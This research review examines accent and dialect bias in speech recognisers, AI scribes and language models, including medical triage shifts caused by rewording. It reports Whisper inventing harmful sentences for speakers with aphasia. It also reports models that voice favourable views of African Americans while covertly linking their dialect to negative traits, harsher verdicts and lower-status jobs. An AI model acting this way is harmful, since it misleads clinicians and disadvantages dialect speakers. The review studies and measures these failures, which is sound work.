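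Metzger and colleagues think the developers' own tests are largely to blame. Only 12 of the 61 English speech evaluations in these systems' technical reports used a dataset intended to cover several accents, while all of them included Mainstream American English. A developer may release a model that is worse at Nigerian English without knowing it, just as developers who filter out dialect text see little change in their test scores.

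An overall average can also hide the problem. Meta tested MMS on all of Common Voice, a collection of recordings in many languages. Accented English makes up a very small part of the collection.

### Silence and invented sentences

A recogniser can also write sentences that nobody spoke. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied in *Careless Whisper* how often this happened to people with aphasia, a difficulty in using language after a brain injury, often a stroke. People with aphasia tend to speak slowly and with long pauses.

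The researchers divided recorded interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, some from people with aphasia and some from a control group without speech impairments. They ran the segments through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

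Whisper invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group, and the gap was slightly larger when the researchers matched the groups by age, gender, education and other characteristics. These figures are probably too low, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

Whisper often got most of the surrounding words right, which makes the invented text harder to spot. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". When a man described how his wife had made him a doctor's appointment, Whisper added a question about what kind of handicap she had. A reader can guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but can't tell from a fluent extra sentence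 alone that it is false.

The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be potentially harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, and 13% contained made-up names, relationships or states of health. Another 8% gave a false impression of the source, for example by adding a web address or thanking viewers for watching. Online videos often thank viewers, which suggests that Whisper had learned from their captions. During stretches of audio without speech, it may have produced text that often accompanied silence or noise in its training data.

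On average, 41% of each segment from people with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the control group. These pauses explain only part of the difference in inventions. In the researchers' statistical model, raising the silent share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of an invention by about 28%, all else equal. Having aphasia was associated with 44% higher odds even after allowing for silence, although that estimate is less certain. Segments with more words also had more inventions.

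OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When the researchers retested the 187 segments the next month, Whisper still invented text in only 12 segments, 9 of which came from people with aphasia. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented no text on the same segments, but the researchers had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the other systems may invent text elsewhere.

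Invented text has become less of a problem, but it persists. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* (2025) tested dictated dental records and found invented text in the output of both Whisper and DigitalTCO, a specialist product, though it was not widespread. Ordinary mistakes were also a concern. One system changed "upper right canine" to "upper left canine", which reads naturally but identifies the wrong tooth.

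### Speech in the clinic

Interviews and dictation are easier to transcribe than much of the talk in health care. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested speech recognisers on real conversations between nurses and patients in home care. Amazon's general recogniser had an average word error rate of 59%, its medical version 62%, and Whisper 84%. A minority of very poor transcripts raised these averages; the medians were 39%, 47% and 73%. All three systems did better with white patients than with Black patients.

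Some of the words speech recognisers miss are short but important. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review, describes an evaluation in which Google's and Amazon's systems failed on "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" over 90% of the time, usually by omitting or distorting them. A patient may use one of these sounds to answer a question about chest pain. The evaluation concerned patients in general, but accents can also cause errors with short words. In *TriageSim* (2026), a set of 814 computer-generated conversations between nurses and emergency patients, a recogniser transcribed "fall" as "four" for a patient with a simulated Chinese accent.

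The error rates in *TriageSim* were 19.4% for Middle Eastern accents, 16.7% for Indian, 14.2% for Australian and 13.2% for Chinese. The simulated Australians, who would be native speakers, had a slightly higher rate than the simulated Chinese speakers. This order may reflect the artificial voices more than real patients, but it is a reason not to assume that a native accent is always easier for a machine.

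A gap in word error rate may shrink or disappear in an AI scribe's finished note. The note omits most of what people said, so many transcription errors never reach it. The language model that writes the note can also correct some of the remaining errors from context.

The most reassuring evidence on accents comes from a British simulation, *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (2026). Researchers at a National Health Service (NHS) test centre in Bristol examined one AI scribe in 2025. In the first experiment, actors played patients in four consultations, about diarrhoea, sleep apnoea, work stress and a headache. They repeated each consultation with five personalities, such as outgoing or anxious. The median number of errors in the notes ranged from 1.5 for conscientious patients to 3.5 for extraverted ones, but the differences were not statistically significant.

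In a paired test of accents, the researchers kept the wording of five consultations fixed and changed only the voices. Most voices were synthetic, with American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish accents, and some came from human speakers, including Nigerians. Neither the patient's accent nor the doctor's significantly affected the number of errors, and human and synthetic voices led to similar numbers. Most errors were omissions, and the scribe rarely invented anything.

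This is good evidence that an accent doesn't always spoil a note. It is weaker evidence that accents make no difference, because with five consultations the experiment could detect only large effects for any one accent. The researchers had chosen voices that were easy to understand, and everyone followed a script in fluent English. A real patient searching for words in a second language would be harder to follow. The underlying transcripts did contain errors linked to accents, including lost sounds at the ends of words, which can turn "can't" into "can".

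The same researchers found a much larger problem with some speech impairments. They used public recordings of people with five kinds of impairment and measured how many words the scribe's recogniser got right. It recognised speech affected by a cleft palate almost perfectly, and did nearly as well with vowel disorders. Accuracy fell sharply for people with a phonological impairment, who replace or leave out sounds in regular patterns, for example by saying "tat" for "cat". The recogniser also made many errors with people who had difficulty forming particular sounds. The recordings were not medical conversations, so the scribe wrote no notes from them, and it is unclear how many of the errors a language model could have corrected.

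Other scribes may not perform like the one in Bristol. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) describes large differences in accuracy between the products on sale, with some performing well and none perfectly.

### Are the notes worse than a clinician's?

A bigger comparison in 2026 was less favourable to AI scribes. Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans, recorded five simulated primary care visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which were written by AI. The human notes scored higher for all five visits.

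Two of the visits included speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise, and in one the speakers wore masks. Federal Practitioner reported that the gaps between the scores of clinicians' notes and AI scribes' notes were widest for noise and masks. In the noisy visit, for a patient with back pain, the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI scribes' notes averaged 20.3.

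TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* lists non-native speakers, noise and masks among the conditions in which AI scribes were less consistent than people. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor who was not involved in the research, told the outlet that scribes might widen existing differences in care. The experiment can't show whether they do, because each visit had its own medical problem and the researchers did not also record the accented visits without the accents. A low score for an accented visit could come from the accent or from the complexity of the case.

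The comparison also favoured the clinicians in some ways. They worked from a recording, with no patient in front of them, so they could give the note their full attention. The AI scribes' notes went to the raters without the editing that a doctor is supposed to do.

The result was different when researchers compared scribes with notes from real appointments. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports on 18 outpatient appointments that had both a clinician's note and a scribe's. The scribe's notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The scribe did better on thoroughness and organisation, but slightly worse on accuracy. The sample is small, and the products and scoring scales differ from those in the Veterans study. Still, a busy clinician's notes are the more relevant comparison for a patient.

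In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), several clinicians who used AI scribes linked errors in medical terms to accents or unclear audio. They also described notes that mixed up the people in the room, including one that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. These reports show what kinds of errors occur, but not whether they are more common for patients with accents.

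### Visits in more than one language

Most evaluations of AI scribes have involved mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, according to *Beyond Time Saved* (2026). But in countries such as Singapore, patients and relatives often switch languages during a consultation, sometimes mid-sentence.

Switching languages does seem to cause difficulty. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) followed a scribe in everyday use and found that its summaries were worse when patients changed language during the visit. It found no difference in quality by the patient's age, background or education, which is useful to weigh against the laboratory results on accents.

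AI scribes may also copy an interpreter's mistranslations into the record. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, 2026) tested this with five scripted visits in English and Spanish, in which the person playing the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. Two scribes wrote notes from the recordings in August 2025. One repeated 11 of the errors (55%) and the other 12 (60%). These mistakes began with the interpreter, so the figures don't measure how often the scribes misheard anyone.

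The scribes repeated far more errors in interpreting the patient's words than in interpreting the doctor's. One scribe repeated eight of the ten errors in interpreting the patient, and the other repeated all ten. They repeated three and two, respectively, of the ten errors in interpreting the doctor. This is probably because the doctor spoke English, so the scribes could use the doctor's original words.

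A note can match what the doctor said and still hide a dangerous misunderstanding. In one visit, the doctor recommended two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes recorded six hours, as the doctor had said, but the patient would have gone home with instructions to take more than the usual daily maximum. In another visit, the doctor asked about bright red blood and black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both scribes recorded that the patient had denied having either.

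The experiment also points to a possible benefit. One scribe picked up a child's wheezing and a yellow crust on a rash from the original Spanish when the interpreter left them out. A doctor who understood no Spanish would have had only the interpreter's version. However, Rabotin didn't compare the scribes with human note-takers.

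## Do language models judge people by their dialect?

A system can get every word right and still misjudge the speaker. People also misjudge each other by dialect. In one American experiment, listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi sounded less trustworthy and more criminal in African American English than in standard English. Language models learn from text written by people with such prejudices, and their assessments of a person's character also vary with dialect. It is harder to establish whether this affects real decisions.

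### The matched guise method

In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues tested how people judge speakers by their language. They recorded bilingual people reading the same passage in French and English, and asked listeners to rate each speaker on traits such as intelligence. The listeners thought they were hearing different people. Because the voice and the content were the same, any difference in how they rated one speaker's two "guises" had to come from the language. Sociolinguists have since applied this matched guise method to dialects and found that Americans attach racial stereotypes to African American English even when nobody tells them the speaker's race.

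Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to next words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

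For each pair of texts, they compared the two probabilities:

association = average of log (probability after the dialect text / probability after the standard text)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and the pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the word with the dialect. Because the method uses probabilities, it can detect a leaning too slight to appear in a chatbot's answer.

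Besides this paired test, the researchers ran a version with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety. It controls less for content but is more realistic, since two job applicants rarely write the same thing. The two versions gave similar results, so the researchers combined them.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested which adjectives 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) associated with African American English. They took the adjectives from a series of studies, begun at Princeton in 1933, in which Americans chose traits from a list to describe ethnic groups. In the first study, the five traits chosen most often for African Americans were lazy, ignorant, musical, religious and stupid. The five adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect were the same for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5: dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant and lazy.

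The researchers conclude that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The comparison is loose because the people described a named group, while the models described the writers of particular tweets. People might have judged those writers just as harshly. The researchers have better evidence that the models respond to this dialect specifically. They also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors, and neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could explain the results.

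The models were slightly less likely to associate speakers of African American English with jobs in general. The average score across 84 occupations was −0.046, or a probability roughly 5% lower. More importantly, psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs least associated with the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard were among the most. Association with the dialect explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

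The researchers then invented trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the choice was between life and death, they chose death in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases. The conviction rates mean little on their own, because the tweets had no bearing on guilt. The important result is the difference between dialects, which was 6.6 percentage points for convictions and 4.9 for death sentences. The differences went in the same direction for every model tested except T5 in the sentencing test, and that exception was due to one of its four versions, T5 base.

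### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see the effect of training on human feedback, which steers a chatbot towards answers that people prefer. Only GPT-3.5 had this training. They asked each model openly about African Americans and also tested its hidden associations with the dialect. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the strongest associated traits for each model.

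| Model | Asked about African Americans | Given text in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

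On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), GPT-3.5's open stereotypes averaged 1.05, significantly more favourable than GPT-3's. Hidden stereotypes averaged −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger models processed the dialect better and also showed less open prejudice, but they showed more hidden prejudice.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers removed the prejudice they knew to look for. Common human feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two varieties equally. Their explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for the effect of feedback comes from comparing two commercial models, which may have differed in other ways too.

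### Newer models

In early 2026 Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam ran a similar comparison on 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, he wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages in both varieties and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models answered "yes" less often for African American English than for the other variety, by 77 percentage points when asked whether the tone was professional, 69 points when asked whether the speaker was educated, and 31 points when asked whether the person was hireable. All 19 models judged speakers of African American English hireable less often.

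When Törnberg instead kept the text the same and changed only the person's name, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names slightly more hireable than people with typically White names, by 3 points on average. Discrimination by name is well publicized and easy to test for, so the contrast fits the idea that developers have corrected the obvious bias but not the subtler one.

His figures for tone and education warrant some caution. A model that calls a text unprofessional may be predicting how employers would see it, and that prediction can be accurate even if the employers are wrong. This defence is weaker for hireability. He also added dialect features systematically, so his texts may contain more of them than people normally write.

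In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models, from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI, to rate the same 2,019 real tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most differences between dialects were small to moderate. One of the largest was in how articulate the tweets seemed, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. When the models saw both versions of a tweet together, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek's model.

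### German dialects

This kind of prejudice extends beyond English and beyond race. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, and they tend to earn less than speakers of standard German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German, and paired each article with a standard German version that a native speaker had corrected.

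In the association task, a model read a passage by each of two writers, one in dialect and one in standard German, and assigned ten adjectives to one writer or the other. Half the adjectives fitted a stereotype of dialect speakers, such as "uneducated", and half meant the opposite. The score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

bias = share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype of standard speakers + share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype of dialect speakers − 1

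Researchers tested ten models on six traits, once with passages in dialect and once with only a statement that the writer used dialect. Of these 120 combinations, 113 showed a significant association, and most of those matched the stereotype. People also commonly see dialect speakers as friendly, but the models often didn't make that association. On a scale where 0 means no pattern and 1 means the model assigned every adjective to the stereotypical writer, GPT-5 mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated".

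In the decision task, the models wrote a short profile of each person and then made a choice, such as who should visit a job stall for psychiatrists and who should visit one for farmworkers. GPT-5 mini scored 0.91 on the education decisions, meaning that about 95% of its choices followed the stereotype. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. As in the American study, scrambled standard text produced less bias than real dialect for nearly all the traits.

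Scores this high are partly a product of the experimental design. The models had to divide adjectives or jobs between two people, and the only information they had about each was how that person wrote. Even a slight preference would produce a score of 1 if a model applied it every time. The scores show how consistently the models follow the stereotype, but give little indication of how much dialect would influence them if they had other information too.

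Bui and colleagues also found that models usually showed more bias when told that someone wrote in dialect than when shown the dialect itself. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found much less prejudice when they named the group. But that group was African Americans, whom developers have tried to protect from insult, and developers have probably paid less attention to Bavarians. Whether a prejudice is open or hidden therefore seems to depend on whether developers have corrected it.

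### Dutch street language, in people and models

In November 2026, Oldenhof and colleagues gave people and models the same task, which none of the experiments above did. The task involved Straattaal ("street language"), a way of speaking that developed among young people in Dutch cities and mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. "Doekoe", for example, means money.

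Eighty-three Dutch speakers first took an implicit association test, which measures how fast people sort words and names that share a keyboard key. They were faster when Straattaal words shared a key with names such as Mohamed or Samira than when they shared one with names such as Martijn or Laura. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, a strong association.

The researchers then asked seven models to assign Straattaal and standard Dutch words to one of two such names. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. Forty people who did a similar task scored 0.84.

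This test doesn't by itself show prejudice, because Straattaal did develop largely in migrant communities and a model's answers may simply reflect that. The researchers also doubt that the test measures anything "implicit". In 100 of 160 rounds, people assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name, which suggests that they had noticed the pattern and were applying a rule.

A rating task gives a better idea of attitudes. People and models rated Straattaal and standard Dutch separately on scales of 0 to 100. The table shows the differences between the two ratings.

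| Straattaal, compared with standard Dutch | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| More associated with a migration background | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| More associated with low social class | 36 | 45 | 46 |
| More associated with youth | 42 | 22 | 23 |
| Rated more negatively overall | 44 | 10 | 6 |

The two models closely matched people's beliefs about who speaks Straattaal but appeared to rate the dialect much less negatively. The last row exaggerates this contrast because a third of the prompts told the models to answer as users of Straattaal, and under that instruction they rated it above standard Dutch. Without the instruction, the average gap across all seven models is roughly 25 points, still well below the human figure. A model can evidently reproduce a stereotype about a dialect's speakers without all the contempt that often goes with it.

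The newest models in these studies date from late 2025. Up to then, associations between dialect and character were common in models from many companies, though their strength varied considerably.

### Moderation and the detection of anger

Social networks use moderation software to find abusive posts, and many chatbots screen messages with similar software, so a misjudged speaker may lose the chance to be heard. In 2019, Sap and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that such software, trained on prejudiced labels, flagged harmless tweets in African American English. Xia and colleagues found that models wrongly flagged as many as 46% of inoffensive posts in the dialect. This figure may be too low if the labels used for checking were prejudiced too, because a harmless tweet that labellers had called offensive would count as correctly flagged.

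*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes another test, in which four moderation models from around 2021 nearly always classified swearing for emphasis as harmless. But when members of a group used a slur about themselves in a friendly or proud way, the models were right only 18% to 40% of the time. Such errors depend on the training data, where harmless swearing is common but friendly uses of slurs are rarer and belong to particular communities.

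Current general-purpose models still show the same tendency, though the gap in Törnberg's experiment was modest. Eighteen of his 19 models rated messages in African American English as toxic more often than the same messages in standard English, by 9 percentage points on average. All 19 detected more anger in the African American English versions.

Software built to detect emotion also misjudges anger. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that, compared with mainstream American English, the best models were more likely to wrongly detect anger and disgust in African American English, and GPT-4o mini missed joy about four times as often. SpanEmo, a specialised model, had a false positive rate of 25% on text with few features of the dialect and 60% on text with many. In a call centre or a clinic, such a system could record a worried person as hostile.

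Many companies now screen text with guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a message is safe. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested two guard models and three other open systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from similar harmless ones. This suggests that moderation still depends heavily on surface wording, though the test compared languages, not dialects, and two of the paper's three authors work for a company, Tuteliq.

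Guard models also disagree with each other. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60, but Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard scored only 0.30, partly because Llama Guard also checks for breaches of privacy and copyright. Whether a message gets through may depend on which guard model a company uses. None of these results is comparable with the 46% from 2019, so it is unclear how far the original problem has shrunk.

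### From prompts to decisions

In most of these experiments, the models were given only a few lines of text, and many of the prompts required them to choose. No court would sentence someone based on a tweet alone, and an employer using AI to choose between candidates would normally give it their qualifications and experience. With better evidence, dialect might matter much less, and a model might decline to answer if allowed to.

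Hofmann and colleagues accept that their tasks are "constructed", but they reply that companies already use AI to select staff, sometimes analyzing applicants' social media posts automatically, and that developers are working on systems to predict legal outcomes. Anyone who adds a language model to such a system also adds the model's associations, and is unlikely to notice them if the usual checks cover only open prejudice.

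Kondapally and colleagues argue that tests of single texts may understate the problem, because employers who rank candidates compare them directly. That is a good point, but their own comparison is unrealistic in another way, because it pairs two versions of the same message that differ only in dialect. Real candidates differ in many respects, and the experiment doesn't show whether dialect would still stand out among them. A convincing test would use complete job applications or case files, vary only the dialect of the person's own statements, and count how many final decisions changed.

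Evidence from more ordinary use suggests that the laboratory results are not purely an artefact, although it concerns how chatbots reply to people, not what they decide about them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages written by native speakers of ten varieties of English and let the models answer freely. Burke (2025) reports in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* that replies to the other varieties were 18% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than replies to American or British English. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, gave vague or wrong answers to questions in African American English. Like the weaker reasoning on dialect text, this may be a failure to understand the question, not a judgement of the customer.

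Models also favour standard English when they aren't asked to judge anyone. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the start of a text in the dialect and compared the probabilities they assigned to two continuations. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room", and all six favoured standard English across the test as a whole. This may only reflect how common each wording is in the training data. But a writing assistant with the same tendency could replace a user's dialect with standard English.

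## Does the way a patient writes change the medical advice?

Most of the experiments on dialect asked models to judge a writer's character or answer puzzles. Health advice is closer to everyday use, because millions of people now type their symptoms into a chatbot, and few of them write in formal medical language. A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has run three paired tests of whether a patient's writing style affects the advice. Rewording a message often changed what the models recommended, but it is less clear whether the changes led to too little care or too much.

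### Nine ways to change a message

For *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues collected 61 cancer patient cases invented by GPT-4 and 147 real questions from a Reddit forum where doctors reply. They left out conditions in which the patient's sex matters medically, such as ovarian or prostate cancer. They then altered each case in nine ways meant to keep the medical facts the same.

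The gender changes represent women and non-binary patients. The uncertain tone represents people with health anxiety, and the colourful tone represents people who describe things dramatically. Typing errors and stray spaces represent patients with limited English or little experience of computers, though faulty software can also cause these errors.

Four models replied to the messages in the role of a doctor: GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which its developer built for medicine. The smaller Llama model then read every reply and extracted yes-or-no answers to three triage questions, which sort patients by the care they need:

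- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient come to a clinic or an emergency department?
- Does the patient need a test, a referral or some other medical resource?

A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so the table shows how many more answers changed when the message was reworded than when it was repeated. A figure of 7 points means 7 more answers in every 100.

| Change | How the researchers made it | Extra shifts in advice to manage at home (points) | Extra wrong advice to manage at home (points) |
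|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | Rewriting by a language model | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | Rewriting by a language model | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain tone | Adding words such as "maybe" and "I think" | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | Adding words such as "wow" and "really" | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Exclamation marks | Replacing full stops | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | Altering 3% of characters at random | 7.0 | 1.8 |
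| Stray spaces | Inserting gaps at 1.5% of positions | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | Converting every letter | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | Converting every letter | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The paper puts the shifts at about 7% to 9%. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes this figure as an increase in suggestions to self-manage, but it counts shifts in both directions. Shifts towards managing at home rose by about 4.6 points on average. Wrong shifts of this kind rose by about 4.1 points, judged against doctors' answers, which were available for only some of the cases.

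A patient can take painkillers at home and still need an appointment next week, so a model can answer "yes" to both the first and second questions. These figures therefore don't show how many people the models told to stay away from a doctor. The answers about visits are a better guide to withheld care. Rewording led the models to drop a recommended visit 3.8 points more often, and to do so wrongly 2.7 points more often. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a necessary visit is "much more harmful than doing the opposite".

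Overall accuracy on the triage questions did not change, so a hospital that checked only the share of correct answers would have missed the increase in recommendations for too little care.

The researchers also tried turning off the randomness in the models' replies, which should mean that any change came from the rewording. The text reports that 24% of recommendations flipped on average, but this result is hard to use because the accompanying table also gives 24% for the unaltered messages, where the figure should be zero.

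### More errors for women?

After the researchers inserted stray spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 points higher for female patients than for male patients. Under most of the nine changes, the models were also more likely to stop recommending a visit for women than for men, including visits the women needed. Advice about managing at home changed more for men overall, but the models wrongly switched more women than men to managing at home.

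The researchers also removed the signs of gender and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. Even the best model was right only 55% of the time, yet similar gaps appeared between the patients each model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. GPT-4 recommended urgent action to none of the cancer patients it guessed were women. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the gender a model infers is key to understanding its bias. But the complaint could instead be influencing the guess, if a model is more likely to guess "female" when a complaint sounds mild.

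A further experiment applied seven of the nine changes to 1,333 cases in the style of medical exams. The researchers left out the two changes of tone because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases. The models' diagnoses were about 7 points less accurate after the changes. The loss was 7.5 points when a model read the written case and 7.6 when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns, although the paper describes the problem as amplified in conversation.

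### Comparing the models with people

None of this shows that a doctor would do better. Doctors also read tone, and two doctors often disagree about the same patient.

The group first included human readers in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), in which Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues asked 36 medical students and four models the three questions. This time the models had to answer "yes" or "no" directly. They almost never advised managing at home and nearly always recommended a test or referral. The students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models did.

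The paper concludes that gender and tone influence models more than they influence people, but its evidence for this is weak. It relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the reworded one. Mutual information can be high only if the answers vary. A model that answers "no" to every message scores zero even though its answers never change, and these models answered "no" to managing at home almost every time.

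The students were more sensitive than the models to the changes made when GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation and then summarised it. The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often for the summaries than for the original cases, and tests or referrals about 20% less often. The summaries may have left out or softened something important, which would also be a concern for doctors who read AI-written notes.

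In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the students with ten physicians, who had an average of 12 years' experience, and tested five models on the two changes of gender and the two of tone. GPT-4o made the rewrites, with instructions to add at most one or two emphatic or hesitant words per sentence. Three physicians read each version of a case, and no physician read more than one version of the same case. The study treated the majority answer on the plain version as correct for every version.

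| | Accuracy on plain cases | Change with a colourful tone (points, approximate) | Average change where the physicians' majority held (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −10 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −16 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −5 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −13 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3 to −4 | −1.3 |

GPT-4o was as accurate as the physicians on plain cases, but its accuracy fell twice as much as theirs when the tone became colourful. Llama's accuracy fell about as much as the physicians' did. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, was fairly stable but not very accurate. Someone who gave the most common answer to each question without reading the case would have been right about 84% of the time.

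The physicians' 5-point drop in accuracy probably overstates their sensitivity to tone. The physicians who read the plain versions had also set the correct answers, so they were bound to agree with them fairly often, an advantage that those who read the reworded versions didn't have. On the same two sets of cases, physicians' accuracy fell by about 4 points when only the gender changed, so the colourful tone seems to have made little difference. The models' answers weren't used to set the correct ones, so this advantage can't explain the models' losses.

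A rewrite might also have changed the medical facts by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. The last column of the table averages the results over all four kinds of rewrite. With a colourful tone alone, GPT-4o lost about 5 points on these cases, roughly half the original figure.

This selection favours the physicians, because it keeps only the cases on which their majority was stable. Their majority view on managing at home changed in 26% of cases when the tone was colourful and in 23% when only the gender was different. With three doctors reading each version, much of this is likely to be ordinary disagreement between them. The evidence that Qwen and DeepSeek are more easily swayed than physicians is therefore strong, but for GPT-4o and Llama the difference is smaller and less certain.

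The disadvantage for women mostly did not reappear in *Sense and Sensitivity*, where few of the differences in accuracy between originally female and originally male patients were statistically significant. MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate about visits for women, but it was still 5.5 points less accurate on the same cases after the researchers rewrote those patients as men. If the model had been reacting to gender, the gap should have reversed, so something else about the cases must explain much of it.

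### Too little care or too much?

*The Medium is the Message* stresses care that models withheld, and *Sense and Sensitivity* care that they recommended needlessly. The papers measure different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

Suppose physicians would recommend a visit for 60 of 100 patients, while a model recommends one for 85 when the patients' messages are plain and 80 when they are colourful. The 2025 paper compared a model's answers across writing styles, which in this example would show five fewer people being told to come in, some of whom may need care. The 2026 paper compared the model's answers with physicians' judgments, which would show at least 20 unnecessary visits whichever way the patients wrote.

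The results also depend on how the models are questioned. In the 2025 paper, the models wrote ordinary replies, and another model had to decide whether each one advised managing at home. Such replies can easily include some home remedies along with advice to see a doctor. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, the group asked a similar set of models yes-or-no questions, and the models almost never advised managing at home. A model that hardly ever gives this advice will look overcautious compared with a physician.

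The correct answers also came from different sources. The 2025 paper used doctors' existing responses, which covered 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions. For the 2026 paper, physicians gave new answers to the three questions. If doctors who reply to strangers online are quicker to suggest an appointment, a model judged against their responses will seem to withhold more care.

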